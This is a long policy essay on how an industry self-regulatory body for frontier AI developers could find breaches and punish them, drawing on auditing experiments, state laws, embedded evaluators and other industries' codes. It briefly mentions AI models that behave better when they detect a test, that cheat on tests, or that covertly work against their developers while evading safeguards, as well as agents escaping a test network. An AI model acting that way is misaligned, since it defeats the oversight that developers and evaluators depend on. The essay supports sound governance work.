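These problems are most acute for the expert seats on a board like the one Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed for frontier AI. Few people understand how to test the most capable models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build the models. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Neither career is suspicious in itself, and a board that excluded everyone with a similar history would lose many of the people best able to spot a misleading answer.

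Money from developers is a separate problem from past employment. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, paid for by its member companies and some philanthropists. Developers also control access to their models and can give researchers free computing time, which may matter more to an academic than cash. An expert on the board who votes against a developer might reasonably wonder whether it will still let her study its next model, even if nobody there has ever suggested it wouldn't.

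FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems for AI models, shows why disclosure needs to come early. The research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024 but didn't make public until December that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open. The funding may not have affected anyone's results, but outsiders had to reconsider figures they had already accepted.

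A sensible conflict-of-interest rule would distinguish between kinds of ties. An expert who holds shares in a developer, as some former employees do, should not judge that developer or its close competitors, because a ruling could change the value of her shares. She also should not judge a company that currently gives her grants or consulting work, or one with which she is negotiating a job. A salary that ended five years ago probably only needs to be disclosed. The rule should also cover ties that could bias an expert against a company, such as a bitter departure from it or a salary from a group that campaigns against it.

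Such a rule would often leave gaps on the board. With only six or so large developers, an expert with grants from two of them would miss a large share of the cases, and in a case like the twelve-member example, two absences can be enough to save a firm. The body would therefore need substitutes, some of whom could come from outside AI, such as people who audit computer security, investigate aircraft accidents or inspect nuclear plants. They would need help with the technical details of training a model, but they know how to spot missing logs and are used to hearing engineers describe a change as only maintenance.

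## Who finds the breaches?

A board can rule only on breaches that somebody reports to it. Most of the conduct covered by drug industry and newspaper codes is public, so a rival company can spot a bad advertisement and a reader can spot a bad headline. An AI developer trains its models, tests them and tries them out on its own work before outsiders can use them, and a breach at that stage may leave evidence only in the company's records.

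California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that outsiders may miss many incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued in November 2026 and that its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that number, and the state may have overcounted. But even if only half of the incidents hold up, outsiders learned of very few of them at the time.

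### Four ways of finding out

Larch's extra week of training is a useful test case, because each method of detection would have a different chance of catching it.

Complaints cost the self-regulatory body almost nothing, and rival developers have the skill to make good ones. They can buy access to Larch's released model and might notice that it does things it couldn't do in the published tests. But they couldn't tell whether Larch had changed the model or the testers had done a poor job. Members of the public can notice harm more easily than they can identify its cause. If the breach involves a model that Larch uses only internally, outsiders can't see what the model does, so they have no basis for a complaint.

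The body could also monitor members itself, as the Swedish examiner does with drug advertisements. For AI, this would mostly mean testing models. Demis Hassabis called in July for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such tests show what a model can do when tested, but not how Larch trained it or what an earlier version did inside the company. To catch the extra week, the body could record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, a short code that changes whenever the file changes, and compare it with the released version's fingerprint. Somebody would have to check the released version on Larch's servers, because customers never receive the file.

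An outside auditor can read the training logs and interview engineers, and would probably find the extra week if the contract covered it. Larch's employees already know about it and may also know why it happened, which no log records. But each sees only part of the company and takes a personal risk by reporting a breach.

| Method | What it can see at an AI developer | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
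| Complaints from rivals or the public | Behaviour of released models; published documents; visible harm | Training, internal use, and incidents the victim never noticed |
| Monitoring by the self-regulatory body | Abilities of the models it tests; records that members must send in | Later changes to a model; records that members leave out |
| Outside audits | Logs, code, staff and internal controls, within the agreed scope | Anything out of scope or between visits |
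| Disclosures by employees | Daily practice, internal discussions and motives | Other teams' work; breaches that staff are afraid to report |

A code therefore has to rely on auditors and employees to find breaches in most of what happens before release. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, and a large experiment in India tested how much that affects audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

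Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its water and air, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

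*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all described the audits as unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

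The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for the audits of 2009 and 2010. It differed from the usual one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
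- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure the same pollutants in the same places, for a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

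Under the usual arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to look suspicious than very low ones. The reforms cut the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems, the firms were still more truthful when the plant didn't choose or pay them, so better auditors are unlikely to explain the improvement.

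About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The pollution board reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

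The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show which part had the largest effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned, and they couldn't afford to do the work at the old price. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the study provides little evidence on whether an industry would keep paying for auditors it can't choose.

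### What carries over to AI

Auditors of AI developers face almost the same conflict of interest. An auditor that Larch hires knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. A self-regulatory body could instead collect a levy from its members, keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them itself.

Random re-checks of an auditor's work could also expose false statements. Suppose Larch's auditor confirms a long list of statements about the company's safety practices, and a second team re-examines each one with a 20% chance. If only one statement is false, the team will probably miss it, but if five are false, the chance that it examines at least one is about 67%, so an auditor who cheats habitually would be taking a large risk.

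The comparison with AI auditing is weakest on measurement. Auditors and colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same technology and procedures, so a large, repeated gap between their numbers was good evidence against the auditor. AI auditors have no agreed quantity to measure. Two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are "robust", and a pay formula that punished disagreement might lead auditors to guess what the second team would write.

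Some of a code's duties are easier to check. An auditor can find out how many days the outside testers had, whether the released model was the one they tested, and whether monitoring was switched on during a training run. The body could re-check those answers and pay auditors for accuracy, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. For questions of judgment, it could ask for a second opinion and publish both sets of reasons. A code that covered only the easily checked duties would leave out much of the danger.

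AI also has far fewer auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while a body for frontier AI might find only a handful of suitable organisations, with different specialities, so random assignment would often send the wrong one. Some AI models may behave better when they detect a test, much as a plant that knows the date of a visit can run its filters that day. More truthful audits may also affect AI developers' behaviour less than they affected plants' behaviour in Gujarat, where a bad report could lead to a penalty.

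### What the new rules require

The White House accord lets each company choose its external auditor. The National Law Review accepts that an auditor chosen this way can still do a meaningful review, but thinks the review's credibility will depend on safeguards that the accord doesn't contain. The Cato Institute sees the choice as an advantage, because companies can hire specialists without the government licensing them first. That is a fair argument about who should be allowed to audit, but it doesn't address the problem in Gujarat, which came from letting the plant choose among certified auditors.

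Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published only in part.

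The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

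This is a large improvement on the accord, because an audit becomes a legal duty and the public sees some of the result. Cooley (2026) describes it as a move from asking companies to document their safety practices to asking them to show that those practices work. But the developer in Illinois still hires the auditor, an arrangement that the Gujarat researchers removed. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor also assesses whether the developer has "substantially" complied, so a lenient auditor could excuse a good deal.

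California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors. It requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislature's digest of the enacted law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, auditors must register before selling the audits the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

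Legislators weakened the auditor independence rules before passing the law. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon afterwards. It also bars audits by anyone with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, which may cover some of those cases. The digest lists no rule on who chooses or pays the auditor.

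A registry may drive out the worst auditors, though Gujarat's certificates didn't. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature, arguing that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. SB 813, which the governor signed the same day, partly addresses this objection. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 describes a new state commission that would write standards and procedures for AI auditors.

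### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept monitoring more intrusive than a yearly audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do it too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

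Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

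Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for its evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR's rights clearly exceed those it had in its earlier work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, but METR had to take many of the company's answers on trust and warned that such a review would fail if a developer tried to game it. People working on site can check some of those answers themselves.

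OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

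Critics said the assessors had less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

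Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement. Both judgments seem right, since the accord doesn't ask for employee-like access.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. But press coverage of the METR agreement doesn't report who pays the six evaluators' salaries. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it non-public access and free computing credits.

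Even an evaluator who takes no money depends on developers for access, as expert board members do. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and although METR has the right to publish, a company can still decline to renew the arrangement. Amodei has since proposed writing embedded evaluators into law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which could remove that threat if the law also let someone other than the developers choose the evaluators.

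### Developers' objections to wider access

Security is the most serious objection. Letting in outsiders gives a thief more accounts to steal and means that more people know how the developer's defences work. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the design of its models from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. METR keeps the embedded team's work separate even from its own researchers on other Anthropic projects. Evaluators can also work on the developer's computers, under the same monitoring as its staff, without taking any files away. With those precautions, six more people add little to the risk a company already accepts from its own employees, though an evaluator who visits every large developer would be an attractive target for spies.

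Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. Details of a training method might help a competitor and also explain why a model cheats on its tests. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that disputes over such information were a major obstacle. Letting evaluators read more than they can publish solves part of the problem, but readers still can't judge whether a redaction was fair, and METR can only tell them that it disagrees. A self-regulatory body bound to secrecy could read the full text and rule on the redaction.

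Access also costs companies money, takes up staff time and sometimes causes delays. The Gujarat reforms nearly doubled the price of an audit, from 24,000 rupees to 45,000, but the cheaper audits were often worthless. For the largest developers, a few more salaries are a minor expense, and the current teams are probably too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would struggle just to keep up with the reading. Small developers have a stronger objection to the cost, and Illinois requires audits only of large ones.

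### Employees who report a breach

Employees already have the access that companies hesitate to give outsiders, but they can lose a great deal by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Several researchers have spoken out since. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Such warnings draw attention to the danger, but a board needs someone to report a specific breach with evidence.

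California gives employees of AI developers the most specific whistleblower protection in the United States. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on the status of each report. Covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

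Most of a developer's staff fall outside that definition. An engineer who happens to see a colleague switch off a safeguard may have to rely on general employment law. Illinois's act adds its own duties on internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it gives private individuals no right to sue. The European Union's general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act breaches.

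None of these laws was written for a voluntary code. Suppose a safety engineer at Larch tells the self-regulatory body about the extra week of training. The body is a private organisation, so it isn't among the recipients that California's act lists, and breaking an industry code does not in itself violate the act. She is in a better position if Larch has copied the thirty-day rule into the safety framework it must publish. The act requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so it would protect her if she took the same facts to the attorney general.

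A code can fill some of the gap by contract. Members could promise not to punish anyone who reports a suspected breach to the body in good faith, and to release current and former staff from any confidentiality agreement that would prevent such a report. METR has similarly proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately. Anthropic employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, so a worried engineer can talk to an outsider without first deciding to become a whistleblower.

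## Which sanctions are strong enough to change what firms do?

A firm has a reason to keep breaking a code if it gains more from doing so than the code's enforcer can make it lose, however good the auditors are. Most self-regulatory bodies can't impose a large enough loss by themselves. Those that do impose one usually rely on someone who controls something the firm needs, such as its licence, insurance or access to customers.

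### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty S deters a breach worth g to the firm when p × S is greater than g, where p is the probability that the firm is caught and punished. Economists usually trace this reasoning to Gary Becker's 1968 essay on crime and punishment.

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, has revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $3.33 billion a month, and can release a model a month early by skipping the thirty-day test. If the early release adds 10% to one month's revenue, the gain from skipping the test, g, is about $333 million. If Larch puts the chance of punishment at one in four, the sanction, S, must exceed about $1.33 billion to outweigh that gain.

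The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of yearly revenue, which would be $1.2 billion for Larch. With a one-in-four chance of paying that, Larch's expected fine would be $300 million, slightly less than it would gain by cheating. The charges that Swedish drug companies paid came to about 0.014% of their sales. The same share of Larch's revenue would be $5.6 million, and Larch would gain about sixty times that from the breach, so it would profit even if it knew it would be caught.

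| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter a $333 million gain | Share of Larch's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $333 million | 0.8% |
| 50% | $667 million | 1.7% |
| 25% | $1.33 billion | 3.3% |
| 5% | $6.67 billion | 17% |

A code that relies on outsiders to complain about what happens inside a developer may well belong in the bottom row, and developers seem very unlikely to let their own regulator fine them a sixth of their revenue. A much smaller fine would be enough if good auditors checked developers' compliance.

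Revenue overstates what Larch gains, because serving extra customers costs money. If Larch keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, g falls to $133 million and the penalty needed at one in four falls to $533 million. The 3% fine would then be more than enough, while $5.6 million would still be far too little. But customers who sign up during that month may stay for years, in which case one month's figures understate g.

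S also includes whatever else the ruling costs Larch. In the original example, the 3% fine fell short by $133 million, and Larch could easily lose that much if a few large customers read the ruling and left. Customers can read it only if the board publishes it. A developer whose customers already expect it to cut corners would lose less.

The formula assumes that firms decide by calculation, and that whoever decides to break a rule also bears the penalty. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch may not worry much about a fine that arrives in two years, when somebody else may have the job. Firms also sometimes follow rules because their staff believe in them, or break them by accident. The formula is therefore best used as a rough check on a proposed penalty. If the penalty falls far short even on generous assumptions, fear of it won't do much to change what firms do.

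### A code without penalties

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, is the main test of what happens when a code has almost no sanctions of its own. King and Lenox found that members cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. They also found that the industry as a whole improved faster after the code started in 1990, but members kept roughly their earlier pace, so the acceleration came from non-members. One interpretation they offer is that the code drew public attention to the firms that hadn't joined.

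Later researchers had two criticisms of this study. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so there was little change in membership from which to estimate the code's effect once the analysis controlled for fixed differences between firms. Firms also choose whether to join. A company that finds its pollution hard to cut might join to learn from others, and anyone simply comparing members with non-members could then mistake that existing difficulty for an effect of the code.

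Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this second problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join the code without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an illustration. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the code.

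"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulatory code, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the code. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of progress. A weak code could have this effect if it persuaded activists and officials to leave its members alone.

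The method needs the plants to be separate in a way they may not be. For example, Dow's engineers might learn a cleaner process in New Jersey and use it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for this kind of problem, but such tests can't catch every version of it. Neither of the two studies found that the code reduced its members' pollution, and I would put more weight on that than on the 15.9%.

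### Why the same code may have prevented accidents

The same two researchers found a much better result for safety. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. The study counted accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

The size of that effect is doubtful. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, about 1.6 a year per 100 compared with 1.1. The 69% comes from a statistical model which estimates that members would have had 4.3 without the code, nearly four times the rate at plants outside it. Members tended to be larger and dirtier firms, so some difference is plausible, but that is a very big one. The result also passes only the most lenient of the usual tests of statistical significance, and the effect on fatal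 accidents alone doesn't pass even that. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the code gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods still suggest that the code helped.

The code had no penalties, and it reduced accidents but not pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by what each goal cost the firm and what the firm got back. The code made chief executives sign a yearly report on safety and the environment, brought them together every quarter with executives who could press them about it, and required plants to audit their own safety. These requirements made senior managers pay attention to safety. They can do that without spending much, and workers who don't want to be hurt will help turn the attention into safer practice.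 A firm also saves money when it avoids an accident. The presentation puts average property damage at $26 million per accident, before any lawsuits or higher insurance premiums.

Reducing pollution, by contrast, usually meant redesigning a production process or buying equipment to treat the waste. The law left several of the chemicals unregulated, so a firm that spent the money often got nothing back. In the formula's terms, a chemical company gained little by neglecting safety and may even have lost money, so a reminder was enough. It gained a lot by continuing to pollute, and the code imposed no penalty for doing so.

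An AI code would probably have duties of both kinds. Larch has strong reasons of its own to seal the network on which it tests its agents, because an escaped agent could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Requiring Larch's chief executive to sign a quarterly report on containment might do some good even without fines. The thirty-day test, however, costs Larch money every time it complies, even if the chief executive has to sign a report.

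### Certificates without consequences

The chemical association had no outside auditors in the 1990s, but from 2005 it required every member to obtain an independent certificate and renew it every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how members' emissions changed after certification with changes at plants outside the code. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied a similar method to 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents, though serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

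These results may be due to what the auditors checked. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, reports that the certificate required a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but not to reach any particular level of emissions. The draft also reports that by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, which left the code less to add. Critics also still doubted the association's threat to expel members, which it had not used.

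In Gujarat, where better audits reduced pollution, the auditors measured the pollution itself and the state could cut off a dirty plant's electricity. These are the obvious explanations for why the results differed from those in the American chemical industry, though the two cases differ in too many other ways to be certain. The White House accord's audits look more like the chemical industry's certificates, since they assess a company's internal controls and carry no penalty.

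### Expulsion and the exit

A threat of expulsion can improve a code by changing who joins it. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four American trade-association programmes in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003). Programmes without a working threat of expulsion tended to attract firms that polluted more than their peers. They found less evidence of this where the association expelled members that failed to comply. A heavily polluting firm gains little from joining an association that will soon expel it. Four programmes are too few to separate the effect of expulsion from other differences between industries, but the result fits club theory.

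The chemical association was a little tougher than its record of zero expulsions suggests. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, in 1996 it began giving a board committee the names of members that were falling behind. Board members and staff then contacted those firms and urged them to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board went further and decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send the ranking to every member.

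As the resignations show, a firm that can leave a voluntary code at any time won't accept a penalty that costs it more than its membership is worth. If Larch values its membership at $50 million, it will resign rather than pay a fine of $1.33 billion, even if the rules allow one. The body can try to bind members by contract to pay for breaches they committed before leaving. Otherwise it has to make membership worth more, most reliably by tying it to something the firm needs.

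Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, by one of the two researchers behind the first emissions study, similarly argues that effective programmes discipline their members with the coercive power of campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The following three codes got their power from a licensing agency and an insurer, from web browser makers, and from a contract with trade unions.

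### Nuclear operators

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, visit each plant every couple of years and rate it from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn each other's ratings at a private annual meeting, so a poor rating is embarrassing. The insurer that the companies jointly own requires them to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating also costs a company money.

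INPO's peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO repeatedly told the company in private that it was running the plant badly, and little changed. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO wrote to the company's directors that management's recovery plan would not fix the problem. The company's two most senior executives left soon after, and the plant didn't restart until 1989.

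INPO knew what was wrong at Peach Bottom, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power to shut the plant down and stop it from earning money. After the shutdown, the directors of the plant's owner had to take INPO's opinion seriously because they needed to convince the commission that the plant was safe to reopen. The other operators also had reason to press for a solution, since another serious accident at any American plant might have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

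King and Lenox compare INPO with Responsible Care and conclude that effective sanctions may have to come from "informed outsiders", who understand the industry but don't belong to it. They also note that INPO's job was easier because it had fewer companies to oversee and regulation had reduced the competition between them. A nuclear operator that shared its safety methods was not helping a rival take its customers. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete more strongly.

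### Web browsers and certificates

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser relies on a list of the authorities it trusts. Authorities and browser makers set the basic rules by voting in an industry forum. The browser makers enforce the rules by removing an authority from the list. Visitors to any site that uses that authority's certificates then see a security warning, so the site's owner quickly buys a certificate from another authority.

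Browser makers have stopped trusting certificate authorities several times. In 2011 they removed DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, after hackers used its systems to issue false certificates, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks. Symantec was harder to remove because it was one of the largest authorities in the world, and removing it immediately would have broken a large part of the web. Google concluded in 2017 that Symantec had supervised its certificates badly for years, and it withdrew Chrome's trust in stages during 2018, starting with the oldest certificates. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor.

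Entrust had a run of smaller breaches rather than one spectacular failure, and in Google's view it had not kept its promises to improve. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust certificates issued from that autumn onward, but would continue to trust existing ones. Entrust sold its public certificate business the following year.

The threat is believable partly because the browser makers have carried it out before, and partly because they lose little by doing so. Websites have other authorities to choose from, and a careful timetable gives them time to switch. Mistakes are also unusually easy to detect, because public logs record nearly every certificate and researchers with no connection to an authority can check them. In the formula, p is high and S is the loss of the whole business.

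The arrangement gives a few browser makers a lot of power, and Google, which runs its own certificate authority, has sometimes judged competitors. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, discusses the evidence in a public forum and reached similar decisions about Symantec and Entrust, which is some reassurance about those cases. But Mozilla's review wouldn't do much to protect an authority that only Google disliked, since most of the world's users browse with Chrome.

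### Clothing factories

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands had relied for years on voluntary codes and private inspections of their suppliers. Within weeks of the collapse, many brands signed a stronger agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which was a contract with two international union federations. It grew to cover more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories.

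The accord could be enforced against both factories and brands. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. If a factory still refused to make repairs after being warned, every brand in the accord had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. A union that thought a brand was neglecting these duties could complain to a steering committee, which had equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. If that failed, the dispute went to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

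Brands therefore had power over the factories, and unions had power over the brands. Few factories could survive without their Western customers, so they took the brands' threats seriously. The brands believed the unions would act because the brands had signed a contract and the unions had both the evidence and a reason to use it. The unions began arbitration against two brands in 2016. Both settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. That is a small sum for a global clothing company, but nobody had been able to get a payment like this under the older codes.

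Arbitration was not the only reason factories became safer. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up a rival programme that gave unions no power to take brands to arbitration, and it too reported that its suppliers had completed most of their repairs. The scale of the disaster had put the brands in both programmes under intense public pressure. A binding contract probably matters more once public attention has faded.

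### Penalties in steps

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems run by their users, and found that the long-lived ones tended to punish in steps. A first offender paid a small fine or was merely embarrassed, and repeat offenders faced heavier penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend the same approach to regulators in *Responsive regulation*. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion and warnings at the bottom, where most cases end, then fines, and the loss of a licence at the top.

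A body whose only sanction is expulsion may never use it. Expelling Larch for one late test would look far out of proportion, and Larch would probably sue. The body would lose Larch's fees and its claim to cover the whole industry. It would also lose access to Larch's training records, leaving the public less well protected. The board and Larch can both foresee this, so the threat of expulsion may not deter Larch.

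A large penalty deters very little if it is rarely used. If expulsion would cost Larch $2 billion, and the body detects half of all breaches and expels a member for one in fifty of those it detects, the expected penalty for a breach is $20 million. A $200 million fine for every detected breach would have an expected cost of $100 million, five times as much.

Graduated penalties help because the board always has a next step that it can justify. They also make expulsion a more credible threat, since each penalty brings it closer and shows that the board means to continue. But the penalties have to rise fast enough. If the first four are trivial, a firm can plan on committing four offences. The gap between one penalty and the next can also be too large. IPSO regularly orders corrections, but its next serious step is a standards investigation, and it has never opened one.

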